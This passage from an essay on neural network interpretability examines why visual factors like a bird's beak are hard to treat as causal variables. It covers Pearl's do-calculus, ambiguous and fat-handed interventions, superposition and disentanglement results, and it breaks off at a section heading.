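Here $\mu$ is the average input with its $i$-th entry replaced by $\alpha$. $\Sigma$ contains the covariances of the inputs, with every entry involving $x_i$ set to zero, and $\nabla^2 f$ contains the second derivatives of $f$. With a further shortcut for large inputs, one computation on a network for handwritten digits took 0.04 seconds instead of 3.04.

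In one test, only the first three entries of a long sequence determined its class, and the trained network was right 98.94% of the time. The method gave those entries scores of 0.48, 0.72 and 0, whereas Integrated Gradients gave them 0.51, 0.28 and 0.20. The zero is correct for the network, which had learned to classify sequences without the third entry, even though that entry matters to the true class. Replacing it with random values in a million test sequences changed no predictions. The same check gives less support to the other two scores, because replacing the first entry changed 1,956 predictions, while replacing the second, which had the higher score, changed only 9.

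The averaging hides how one variable's influence on an individual output depends on the other variables. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue against Integrated Gradients using the function $y = ab$ and a reference point where both inputs are 2. Integrated Gradients gives $a$ a score of about 3.5 for the input $(3, 5)$ and about 51 for $(3, 100)$, which they call misleading because $a$ is 3 in both cases. Their own measure gives $a$ the same score in both. If $b$ averages 10 and $a$ ranges from 0 to 4, that score is $3 \times 10 - 2 \times 10 = 10$. Yet lowering $a$ from 3 to 2 reduces the output by 5 in the first case and by 100 in the second. The average effect is therefore a poor answer to a question about one photograph.

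The approximation is built around the average input, and the average of 1,000 bird photographs is a blur unlike any of them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also assume smooth functions, but many image networks use ReLU, which makes the class scores piecewise linear, so the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The correction term then disappears, leaving only the network's score for the blur. A more basic problem is that beaks appear in different places in different photographs. Setting one pixel to pink in every photograph neither creates nor destroys a beak, so each pixel could have an average effect near 0 on network A, even though the beak has an effect of 1.

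Their main experiment with images ran in the opposite direction, from variables to pixels. They trained a generative model, a network that produces images from a short list of numerical variables, on handwritten digits and measured how setting each variable changed the pixels. The variable for the digit "8" raised the values of the pixels where an 8 appears, and two other variables seemed to control its rotation and size. They could measure the effects of nameable factors because the generative model had variables for them, which an ordinary classifier lacks.

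### Cutting paths between layers

Effects on units are easier to interpret, because a unit can respond to the same pattern in different places. Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, intervened on the connections that carry a unit's value to the next layer. If $w_j$ are the weights on the connections leaving unit $j$, the effect of cutting them is

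$$TE_j = \hat{Y}_{w_j = 0}(X) - \hat{Y}_{w_j\ \text{unchanged}}(X),$$

with every other weight fixed. They start at the output for one class, such as the digit 3, and work backwards:

1. Cut each unit in the last hidden layer off from the class output and record the change for many images.
2. Test whether the average change differs from zero at the 5% significance level.
3. Keep the units whose removal lowers the class score, and set aside as distracting those whose removal raises it.
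4. Move to the layer below, and cut only the connections that lead to the units kept in the previous round.

The result is a small graph of units for each class. In LeNet, an early network for digits, the graph for the digit 3 contained eight units in the second convolutional layer. The graphs were stable across 1,000 runs in which Ahmad and colleagues weakened the connections by different amounts instead of cutting them. Every run picked out 98% to 100% of the same units. They also tested four larger networks trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. Removing fewer than 20% of the most important units caused a steep fall in accuracy on the class concerned, and removing distracting units could correct wrong predictions without retraining.

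These experiments are strong evidence about the units because each one changes the network and records the result, but they do not identify any visual factor. In one example, a network labels a white wolf "malamute", and the method's maps mark the head and body. As with the spoonbill's heat map, a viewer still has to work out which factor in those regions matters. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they do not aim to extract abstractions people can interpret and that some may consider this a limitation.

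### Two stages, only one of them known

The lecture's claim is defensible if it means that a network is a causal model over pixels and units, but not over beaks and water. The slides blur this distinction by defining features as those the trained network has learned, then listing beak, neck, legs, feathers, water, grass and teeth. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers use "feature" in different senses. The word can mean a meaningful piece of information in a network's activations, without implying that it corresponds to a factor that generated the data. The claim that some group of units acts as a "beak" variable is a hypothesis that needs its own test, known as causal abstraction.

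Goyal and colleagues place the factors in a larger model with two stages:

$$(C_0, \dots, C_k) = h(\epsilon_C), \qquad I = g(C_0, \dots, C_k, \epsilon_I), \qquad Y = f(I).$$

The factors $C_0, \dots, C_k$ arise together through some process $h$, the process $g$ turns them into an image $I$, and the classifier $f$ turns the image into an output. The symbols $\epsilon_C$ and $\epsilon_I$ are independent noise. For the bird photographs, the graph is

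$$\text{place} \;\rightarrow\; \{\text{beak},\ \text{water}\} \;\xrightarrow{\;g\;}\; \text{image} \;\xrightarrow{\;f\;}\; \text{output}.$$

| | From factors to image | From image to output |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Mostly unknown: bird habits, light, optics, the photographer's choices | Known exactly |
| Setting one variable | Requires a new photograph or an edited one | Exact, for any pixel or unit |
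| Common causes | Likely, and often unrecorded | None beyond the image itself |
| Repeating the same case | Rarely possible | Always possible |

The factors can influence the output only through the image. The effect of a bird's bill therefore depends on how the image is produced as well as on the network $f$, and knowing $f$ perfectly is not enough to calculate it. Suppose a picture shows a spoonbill standing in still water, with its bill reflected below it, and a network outputs "spoonbill" whenever a picture contains a flat bill anywhere. If the bird had a different bill, both flat shapes would disappear and the output would change. If someone edits out only the upper bill, the reflection remains and the output stays the same. The bill's effect is 1 when the change is made to the bird and 0 when it is made to the picture. Goyal and colleagues therefore define the effect relative to a stated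 process $g$ that produces the image.

The two stages also explain the slides' remark that it is impossible to intervene on all pixels. Setting any one pixel is easy, but as Goyal and colleagues observe, an image can have millions of pixels with hundreds of possible values each, so nobody can try every combination. There are far fewer nameable factors, but even one is hard to intervene on, because pixels make up a depicted beak and do not cause it, as *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) explains.

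### Formal inputs and features of the world

Janzing and colleagues draw a similar boundary for algorithms that receive a list of named features. They write $\tilde{X}_j$ for the true feature of an object and $X_j$ for the number that someone enters into the algorithm. In ordinary use the two are equal. An intervention changes $X_j$ and leaves $\tilde{X}_j$ alone, like typing a false income into a loan program without changing anyone's pay. For a set $T$ of inputs fixed at the values $x_T$, the expected output is

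$$E[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_{\bar{T}})].$$

The remaining inputs $X_{\bar{T}}$ keep their usual joint distribution.

Attribution can therefore be exact when the inputs are named features, even if the causal relations in the world are unknown, but the result concerns only the algorithm. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) uses the loan case to show how easily people misread it. The formula's relation between an applicant's entries and the predicted decision is correct by definition, but it does not show what would make the applicant more or less likely to default. Changing one circumstance in real life may also change the others, while the formula holds the others fixed by design.

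The method of Janzing and colleagues depends on each input $X_j$ recording one feature $\tilde{X}_j$, so intervening on the entry for income has a clear meaning. An image classifier's formal inputs are pixels, and no pixel records the beak. The formula still gives correct effects for pixels or patches, but finding the effect of the beak requires a further link between patches and the beak.

It is also possible to put the causal relations of the world into the attribution. Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, join the network to a causal graph of its input features. Their example is a relay race in which runner A hands over late, B hands over late as a result, and C finishes late. The intrinsic contribution of B is only the delay that B adds, not the delay inherited from A. For a feature $X_j$, they measure how much of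 the output's variation comes from that feature's own noise $U_j$:

$$\mathrm{ICC}(X_j \rightarrow \hat{Y} \mid I) = \phi(\hat{Y} \mid U_{I \cup \{j\}}) - \phi(\hat{Y} \mid U_I).$$

The function $\phi$ gives the share of the output's variance that the listed noise terms explain, and $I$ is the set of features already taken into account. The full score averages this difference over possible sets or orders.

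The intrinsic score can give the opposite answer to the method of Janzing and colleagues. Suppose a network receives two numbers, one for place and one for water, and outputs the second. Place completely determines water in the bird collection, so water has no noise of its own. Its intrinsic contribution is therefore 0, and place receives the entire score although the network ignores that input. The method of Janzing and colleagues, which intervenes on the formal inputs, gives the entire score to water. The intrinsic score measures where the variation comes from in the world. Someone who wants to know why a classifier made its decision usually needs the other score, which measures what the network uses.

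Saha and colleagues also require a causal graph without loops or hidden common causes. They tested their two scores on three datasets of named features, one synthetic and two real, which covered cars and criminal records. When they zeroed the features that each method ranked as unimportant, the output changed least with their scores on both real datasets, though the margin was small (0.517 and 0.518 against 0.548 for the best alternative on the criminal records). On the synthetic data, their scores tied with most of the alternatives. None of the datasets contained images, and nobody has such a graph for images.

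### Pearl's three rules and the lecture's three steps

The slides present the test for a causal factor as "3 Rules of Causal Inference" and cite Pearl's paper on the do-calculus. Pearl's rules are instead a method for rewriting a probability that contains interventions, ideally until no $do(\cdot)$ remains, so that someone can estimate it from ordinary observations.

The rules refer to a causal graph $G$ and four separate sets of variables, $X$, $Y$, $Z$ and $W$. A bar over a set, as in $G_{\overline{X}}$, means deleting all arrows into it, and a bar under a set, as in $G_{\underline{Z}}$, means deleting all arrows out of it. The symbol $\perp$ stands for d-separation, which holds when the variables after the vertical line block every path between the other two sets. A variable after the line blocks any path on which it is a link in a chain or a common cause. A common effect blocks a path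 unless it, or something it influences, appears after the line.

**Rule 1** allows someone to add or drop an observation:

$$P(y \mid do(x), z, w) = P(y \mid do(x), w) \quad\text{if } (Y \perp Z \mid X, W) \text{ in } G_{\overline{X}}.$$

**Rule 2** allows someone to exchange an intervention for an observation:

$$P(y \mid do(x), do(z), w) = P(y \mid do(x), z, w) \quad\text{if } (Y \perp Z \mid X, W) \text{ in } G_{\overline{X}\,\underline{Z}}.$$

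**Rule 3** allows someone to add or drop an intervention:

$$P(y \mid do(x), do(z), w) = P(y \mid do(x), w) \quad\text{if } (Y \perp Z \mid X, W) \text{ in } G_{\overline{X}\,\overline{Z(W)}}.$$

$Z(W)$ contains the members of $Z$ that are not ancestors of any member of $W$ in $G_{\overline{X}}$. Pearl reports that the rules are complete for causal effects, which means that if no sequence of the rules removes every $do(\cdot)$, observations and the assumed graph together do not determine the effect.

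The bird example shows them at work. Let place influence both beak and water, and let only beak and water influence the output $y$. To find the effect of water, first split the probability by whether the picture shows a beak $b$:

$$P(y \mid do(\text{water})) = \sum_b P(y \mid do(\text{water}), b)\, P(b \mid do(\text{water})).$$

With the arrow from place to water deleted, the only path from water to the beak runs through their common effect $y$, which blocks it. Rule 3 therefore turns the last factor into $P(b)$. With the arrow from water to the output deleted instead, the only path from water to $y$ runs through place and the beak, and observing the beak blocks it. Rule 2 then turns $do(\text{water})$ in the first factor into an observation of water. The result is

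$$P(y \mid do(\text{water})) = \sum_b P(y \mid \text{water}, b)\, P(b),$$

which is the adjustment formula that gave water an effect of 0 on network A. Rule 1 explains why nobody had to record the place, since it adds no information about the output once water is set and the beak is known.

| | Pearl's rule | Step in the lecture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add or drop an observation | Fix the feature under test |
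| 2 | Exchange an intervention for an observation | Change all the other factors |
| 3 | Add or drop an intervention | Revert those changes and note the attribution |

Pearl's paper uses "insertion" and "deletion" for terms in an equation, whereas the slides use them for things in a picture. The lecture's steps describe a controlled experiment, which is what the do-calculus helps people avoid. The steps are also incomplete as an experiment. If a network outputs "spoonbill" whenever an image contains a beak or water, an investigator who keeps the beak and varies everything else will never see the output change. This shows that the beak is sufficient. To learn the beak's effect, the investigator must repeat the procedure without it and compare the average outputs.

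Because of the mix-up, the slides' statement that Rules 1 and 2 are not feasible in deep learning is wrong if taken literally. Pearl's rules are theorems that hold for any causal graph without loops, including a network's computational graph. They are unnecessary there because an investigator can carry out any intervention on pixels or units directly. The lecture's main conclusion is unaffected by the mix-up, because it needs only the premise that an experiment on a factor requires a way to set that factor, which the network does not supply.

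If people label the factors in each photograph and can defend a causal graph over them, the do-calculus may let them calculate a factor's effect even when editing the images is too difficult. Goyal and colleagues doubt that this works for natural images, because there are too many possible common causes to record them all. If wetlands also have reeds and the network responds to reeds, adjusting for the beak alone gives the wrong effect for water. Adjusting for place also fails, because the collection has no wetland pictures without water for comparison. Adjusting for the image itself fails because fixing the image also fixes the output, which leaves no effect of water to measure.

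## Why visual factors are not separate variables in an image

### What pixels do to a feature

In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt say that the pixels of a photograph constitute the beak it shows, as atoms constitute a table. The pixels do not cause that beak, but the bird's real beak causes some of the pixel values by reflecting light into the camera.

This distinction depends on whether someone can change the two things independently, at least to some extent. The sprinkler and the wet floor meet this test because anyone can wet the floor with a bucket while the sprinkler is off. The bird's real beak and the pixels also meet it, because retouching the photograph doesn't change the real beak. The depicted beak and its pixels don't, because nobody can remove the beak from the picture without changing any pixels.

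The reverse does not hold, because many different images show a beak, and brightening it slightly leaves it in place. A feature of an image is therefore a macro-variable, a variable defined as a function of many smaller ones. The main example in the paper is

$$C(I) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if image } I \text{ contains a horizontal bar} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The usual definition of an intervention, which cuts a variable off from its causes, does not fit such a variable. The pixels do not cause the bar, so there is no causal link from them to cut, and it would be a contradiction to set $C$ to 1 without changing the pixels of a picture that has no bar.

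### Changing one feature and keeping the others

Chalupka and colleagues therefore separate two operations. A visual manipulation, $man(I = i')$, replaces the whole image with another image $i'$ and leaves the world that produced the original alone. An intervention on a feature is a visual manipulation with a condition attached. If the original image has the values $C = c$ and $S = s$ for two features, then

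$$do(C = c') \;\text{ means }\; man(I = i') \;\text{ with }\; C(i') = c' \;\text{ and }\; S(i') = s.$$

For a classifier, the manipulation only requires running the network on $i'$. The hard part is finding an $i'$ that meets the condition.

Average brightness and shape are not separate variables because both depend on every pixel in the picture. Suppose a 10 by 10 grid of black and white pixels has 30 scattered black pixels, so that its brightness, the share of white pixels, is 0.7. Let a bar be a complete row of black pixels. If three of the black pixels are in the fourth row, blackening the rest of that row makes a bar but also lowers the brightness to 0.63. Keeping the brightness at 0.7 requires turning seven black pixels elsewhere white. Adding the bar without changing the brightness therefore means editing pixels outside the bar, which makes the scattered dots sparser. If the network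 responds to the density of the dots, the condition has to cover that feature too.

No suitable image exists when the number of black pixels is very low or very high, because a picture with a bar has at least 10 black pixels and a picture without one has at least one white pixel in each row.

| Brightness | Picture with a bar | Picture without a bar |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Possible | Impossible |
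| 0.1 to 0.9 | Possible | Possible |
| Above 0.9 | Impossible | Possible |

In some pairs of features, neither can ever change without the other. Chalupka and colleagues remark that $x$ and $2x$ cannot be two distinct causal variables, and in these pictures the same is true of brightness and the number of black pixels.

The property missing here is what James Woodward, a philosopher of causation, calls independent fixability. A set of variables has it if interventions can set each variable to any of its possible values while holding the others at any of theirs. Prabhushankar and AlRegib ask for the same property in their lecture slides when they call for disjoint features. The bar and the brightness have it only in the middle row of the table.

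Independent fixability, the requirement that each variable can be set while the others are held fixed, should not be applied to a feature and its own pixels. No experiment can change a beak while holding its pixels constant, so the lack of a result from one is no evidence that the beak has no effect on the network's output. Some philosophers argue that higher-level properties cause nothing because the physical details underneath already produce every effect, which would imply that only the pixels affect the output. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such arguments rest on wrong assumptions about what to hold fixed.

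### Ambiguous manipulations and the older face

The definition of $do(C = c')$ can also admit too many images. In the bar example, it does not specify which seven black pixels should turn white. If the network's output depends on which pixels are chosen, "add a bar" has no single effect.

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) describes this problem with a hypothetical medical case. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

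| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In Spirtes and Scheines's imaginary population, the overall rate of heart disease is 0.48. A drug that sets total cholesterol to "medium" could cut a patient's risk to 0.1 or raise it to 0.8, depending on which component of cholesterol it changes. A randomised trial of one such drug would give a single figure, and the results would not show that another drug with the same effect on the total could do the opposite. Spirtes and Scheines think it is better to report the whole range, to weight the possibilities by how likely they are, or to answer "can't tell".

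Some sums are unambiguous. In a second version of the example, both ways of reaching a medium total give a heart disease risk of 0.3, so a doctor who cares only about heart disease need not know which one the drug produces. The difference still matters for another disease in the example, which has a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. A variable can therefore have a definite effect on one outcome but not on another. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward argues that a macro-variable counts as a cause only if its effect is definite. Gas temperature meets this condition for pressure because nearly every arrangement of molecules with the same temperature produces the same pressure.

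Chalupka and colleagues define the variable $C$ by grouping images according to their effect on the behaviour under study. $C$ therefore meets the condition by construction, but a factor that people picked out by name may not.

For example, an editor asked to make a face older can add wrinkles, turn the hair grey or change the shape of the face. Suppose a network scores how likely it is that a person is smiling. Wrinkles around the eyes raise the score by 0.3 because they resemble laughter lines, grey hair has no effect, a heavier jaw lowers the score by 0.2, and the effects add up. Making the face older then changes the score by 0.3, 0 or −0.2 if the editor makes one of these changes, and by 0.1 if the editor makes all three. Someone whose software only adds wrinkles will find a large positive effect of age and have no reason to doubt it.

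Holding the hair and the face shape fixed does not solve this. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, points out that when a variable is a sum, like total cholesterol, holding one component fixed turns an intervention on the sum into an intervention on the other component. Here, the experiment would measure the effect of wrinkles. That effect is worth measuring, but the result should be reported as the effect of wrinkles.

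People may also disagree about what a word covers. Dong discusses race, which some accounts define by biology and others by social circumstances, so "changing" it means changing different variables under each account. Looking old is less contested, but one viewer may count grey hair as part of it and another only the skin. Asking about the person instead of the picture partly solves this, for example by asking how the same portrait would look if it had been taken twenty years later. Real ageing then determines the mixture of wrinkles, hair and shape, but that mixture varies from person to person, and producing the edited image requires a trustworthy model of how people age.

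### Edits with side effects

An edit can also change something that nobody would count as part of the factor. Dong sets out Woodward's conditions for an ideal intervention on $X$ when the question is its effect on $Y$. The intervention overrides the other causes of $X$, it affects $Y$ only through $X$, and it is independent of everything else that causes $Y$. An intervention that reaches $Y$ by a second route is called fat-handed, like a hand too thick to press one key at a time:

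$$X \leftarrow \text{edit} \rightarrow Z \rightarrow Y, \qquad X \rightarrow Y.$$

The standard medical example is obesity. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman argued that mortality would be lower in a trial that reduced obesity through exercise than in one that reduced it through diet, because the two methods have different side effects. They concluded that obesity is a poor causal variable for policy. Dong objects that the two results could differ even if obesity itself has one consistent effect on mortality, and that researchers might recover this effect by measuring and removing the side effects.

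Suppose the ageing software adds glasses because many of the older people in its training photographs wore them. The glasses hide the eyes and lower the smile score by 0.3. The three signs of age together raise the score by 0.1, so the complete edit lowers it by 0.2. The investigator can put the same glasses on the original face, measure the change in score and subtract it from the total change. This works only if the effects of the glasses and the signs of age are additive. If the glasses also cover the wrinkles, it is safer to take the glasses off the aged face and run the network again.

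An ambiguous manipulation cannot be corrected this way, because it has no single effect to recover. The investigator has to specify the factor more narrowly or replace it with its components. The definition of the factor determines which of the two problems an edit has. Grey hair is a side effect if "older" refers to the skin, but a component if "older" refers to the whole appearance, so the investigator has to define the factor before judging the edit.

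Every edit to a beak also changes pixels that affect the output, but that alone does not make the edit fat-handed. Dong notes that when a causal graph includes the smaller variables that make up $X$, the second condition has to allow for the path through them. Repainting the beak's own pixels is how one changes the beak, while a smudge left on the feathers beside it is a side effect.

### Parts, absences, textures and positions

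A beak is part of a head, so removing the whole head also removes the beak. On network A, which responds only to the beak, removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, and an explanation that added the two effects would count the beak twice. Splitting the head into "beak" and "rest of the head" avoids the double count. All four combinations of present and absent parts can then be drawn, but one of them is a beak without the rest of the head, which is off-distribution for any network trained on photographs of birds. Some features are also undefined when a part is missing. An image without a beak has no beak length, so an intervention that removes the beak cannot hold its length fixed.

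Woodward stresses that only variables can stand in causal relations, whereas parts and wholes are objects. Removing a beak changes the head, but the beak's absence does not *cause* the head to be incomplete. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* explains such links by fat-handed interventions, in which one action changes both the part and the whole.

A factor can affect a classifier's output by being absent, in which case it has no pixels in the image. According to Hesse and colleagues, a unit encodes the absence of a factor in a given image if adding the factor would lower the unit's activation. They trained a very small network to tell pictures with a green pixel from pictures without one. The network learned positive connections from red and blue to the "no green pixel" output, and a negative connection from green. When they ran Integrated Gradients on a picture without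 green, the resulting map marked only the red and blue pixels.

The only way to test such a factor is to add it, and in a photograph the addition covers whatever was there before. Absence is also ambiguous. A flamingo's curved neck is absent whether the picture has a spoonbill's neck, a duck's neck or a patch of grass in its place, and the network may treat these differently. Painting the region black isn't neutral either, because black areas can have a meaning of their own in natural images, as Hesse and colleagues observe. Swapping one bird's neck for another's removes one factor and adds another, so a change in the output may be due to either.

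A leopard's spots cover its whole body, so they share pixels with its outline, its colour and the shading that makes it look round. An editor can replace the spots with plain fur and keep the outline, but cannot delete the texture, because any visible surface has one. The measured effect of a texture depends on what replaces it, just as the result of a deletion test depends on the fill-in. If the new fur also changes the animal's average colour, the edit is also fat-handed. This matters in practice because a 2018 paper by Geirhos and colleagues, cited in the lecture slides, reported that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture.

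Finally, the same part appears at different positions and sizes, which is behind the objection of Prabhushankar and AlRegib that no fixed set of pixels is the beak in every photograph. The horizontal bar shows how far the objection goes. If $b_{rc}$ is 1 when the pixel in row $r$ and column $c$ is black, then

$$C(I) = \max_r \,\min_c \, b_{rc}.$$

The minimum over a row is 1 only if the whole row is black, and the maximum over the rows is 1 if at least one row is all black. Every pixel belongs to the bar in some pictures and to the background in others. If each pixel is black with probability one half, flipping a single pixel changes whether there is a bar in at most one picture in 512, since the other nine pixels in its row must all be black. $C$ is still well defined, because a feature does not need a fixed set of pixels as long as a rule can find it in each picture.

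Nobody can write down a rule for identifying a beak from pixel values. A person or another program has to locate the beak in every photograph, and the variable "beak" includes any mistakes they make. If the program misses beaks seen from the front, an experiment that uses it measures the effect of beaks seen from the side.

### The comparison with medicine and economics

Causal variables in other sciences overlap too. Obesity shares its causes and much of its physiology with blood pressure, and economists study the effect of the price level, which is an average of many prices. Chalupka and colleagues accept that it can be impossible to change one feature of an image without changing another, but they deny that this problem is unique to images. They expect physical constraints to restrict interventions much more in the other sciences, where researchers cannot alter a patient's body as freely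 as the pixels of an image.

The strictest response would be to give up such variables. The statistician Paul Holland held that only treatments, such as a drug or a diet, can be causes, because an attribute of a subject cannot change without other attributes changing. Hardly any visual factor would count as a cause by this standard. Dong finds it too restrictive, since scientists successfully study the effects of mass, chemical composition and physiological states. Coarse variables are also easier to measure and support more general claims, so moderate ambiguity can be worth accepting.

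This reply is right that overlap alone does not disqualify a variable, but it understates two differences. First, researchers in these fields can often switch to better variables. When cholesterol turned out to be ambiguous, they could replace it with LDL and HDL, which a blood test measures separately. Bad variables still cause trouble in these fields, and *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) shows that they can mislead standard methods of causal search as well as make manipulations ambiguous. But "looks old" and "beak" have no agreed list of components to switch to. Second, each component, such as wrinkles, is another pattern in the same pixels and raises the same questions about how to change it.

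The freedom to set any pixel is also a limited advantage, because it allows edits that produce unrealistic images. The network will return a score for an image of a beak floating in the air just as it does for a photograph. In medicine, the physical constraints that make interventions difficult also keep them realistic, since a drug can only produce a physically possible patient and a real outcome. Someone who edits images has to check for realism separately.

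Testing for ambiguity is easy with images because an investigator can repeat the same case as often as needed. In a photograph of a spoonbill, the investigator can replace the flat bill with the bill of a duck, a heron or a finch, in several versions each, and run the network on all of them. If the score for "spoonbill" falls by about the same amount every time, the investigator can reasonably speak of the effect of the flat bill on this network's output for this picture. If the score falls a lot with the heron's bill and only a little with the duck's, the explanation has to specify the replacement.

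## Why the factors are hard to find inside the network

### Units that respond to several features

An investigator who finds the beak difficult to change in a photograph could try to change it inside the network. Software can set any unit to an exact value, so if one unit stood for the beak and another for the water, they would be the missing variables. Some units come close to this. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that many units in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, each respond to one recognisable pattern, such as a curve.

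Some units are polysemantic, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines as responding to many unrelated features. These features need not match visual factors. Suppose one unit responds both to flat bills and to ripples on water. Setting the unit to zero removes the network's evidence of both, so this is a fat-handed intervention on either one. If the score for "spoonbill" then falls, the investigator cannot tell which loss caused it.

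A unit can be polysemantic even when the layer has enough room for every feature. Suppose a beak adds 1 to each of two units, while water adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. Both units respond to both factors, but their sum depends only on the beak and their difference only on the water. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe this case as a rotation. The features' directions are still perpendicular, but they do not line up with the units. An investigator who knew the directions could change one feature without changing the other.

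### Three features in two dimensions

The harder case is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues model the activations $h$ as a sum of directions,

$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its direction. A layer of $n$ units has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, so if there are more features than that, some directions must overlap.

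Suppose a layer has two units and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$ for the beak, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ for water and $(-0.5, -0.87)$ for reeds. The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. To recover a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero.

| Picture shows | Activations | Beak reading | Water reading | Reeds reading |
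|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Water | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Beak and water | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Beak, water and reeds | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None of them | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are exact as long as a picture shows at most one of the three features. If each feature appears independently in 10% of pictures, this is true of 97.2% of them, so the network gains a third feature with few inexact readings. If each appears in half of the pictures, the readings are exact only half the time.

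Elhage and colleagues observed this dependence on rarity when they trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. A large layer has room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of units. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of what they found in small networks applies to real ones.

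Superposition also makes interventions inside the network unreliable. Suppose a picture shows only water, and an investigator "removes the beak" by setting the part of $h$ that lies along the beak's direction to zero. The activations change from $(-0.5, 0.87)$ to $(0, 0.87)$, and the water reading falls from 1 to 0.75. If the network relies on water, its output may change, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that a beak had mattered in a picture without one. The correct edit subtracts the beak's value times its direction, but the beak reading does not always equal that value. In the picture with both beak and water, the reading is 0.5 and the value is 1.

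### Why images alone do not determine the factors

An alternative is to train a network to learn a disentangled representation, an internal code in which each coordinate varies with only one factor. Many researchers hoped that networks could learn such codes from unlabelled images if training favoured codes with statistically independent coordinates. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions about both the model and the data.

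Their theorem concerns factors $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, with $d > 1$, that vary independently, so that $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. For any such factors, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, and yet

$$\frac{\partial f_i(z)}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j,$$

almost everywhere. Every coordinate of the new code therefore depends on every factor.

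The proof is easiest to follow with two normally distributed factors. Let $z_1$ be the width of a bird's bill and $z_2$ the water level, both with mean 0 and variance 1. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after a rotation. Rotating by 45 degrees gives

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Each new coordinate again has variance 1, and their covariance is $(1 - 1)/2 = 0$. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so the new code has the same distribution as the old one. But raising $z_1'$ by 1 while holding $z_2'$ fixed raises both the bill width and the water level by 0.71. Suppose a process $G$ turns the factors into images. A second process that undoes the rotation and then applies $G$ produces the same images from the new code, with the same frequencies, so it is impossible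 to tell which code is right from the images alone, however many there are.

For factors with other distributions, the proof converts each one separately to a normal variable, rotates the result and converts back. If $T$ is the conversion and $A$ is a rotation that mixes all coordinates, the whole map is $f(z) = T^{-1}(A\,T(z))$. Infinitely many rotations do this, so there are infinitely many mixed codes.

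A similar ambiguity exists in parts of a trained classifier. Elhage and colleagues point out that in some layers one can transform the activations and apply the reverse transformation to the weights that follow. This changes what the coordinates represent but leaves the network's output the same for every input. It does not work in layers where a function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately. Features in those layers have some tendency to line up with units, but this is not guaranteed.

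The theorem leaves open whether a method's assumptions happen to suit real images. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. Each model compressed an image into ten numbers and reconstructed the image from them, with a penalty that pushed the numbers towards independence. The models covered six methods, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which set the starting values for training.

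The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Including penalty strength raised this to 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good runs. Settings that worked well on one dataset matched or beat a random choice on another in only 59.3% of trials. The images were mostly synthetic, with a few factors that varied independently, so conditions were more favourable than with ordinary photographs.

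### Factors that occur together

In photographs, beaks and water are correlated. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) shows that correlation resolves the ambiguity in favor of the wrong code, an entangled one whose coordinates mix the factors. Suppose a model draws its coordinates independently and gives beak and water one each. It will generate many spoonbills on dry land, although the photographs contain few. A model that mixes the two factors can match the photographs better. The paper proves that, under certain smoothness conditions, a model with independent coordinates can fit correlated data perfectly only if its code is entangled.

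Two visual factors were harder to separate inside a model when they were correlated in the rendered scenes used to train it. In Shapes3D, a dataset of simple coloured objects in a room, the object's size was tied to the viewing angle. A score for how hard these two factors were to separate rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.38 with the strongest correlation, while the typical score for other pairs was 0.09. The effect was much smaller in two other datasets, where the correlated pair scored 0.17 and 0.20, against 0.13 and 0.16 for other pairs.

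Among the models trained on Shapes3D images in which size and angle were strongly correlated, the most disentangled had one coordinate that followed the usual combinations of the two factors and another that captured departures from them. This resembles the rotated code for bill width and water level. The model could still reconstruct scenes with combinations it had never seen. Its code contained the information about both factors, but no single coordinate could be set to change only one of them.

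### What labels, pairs and interventions add

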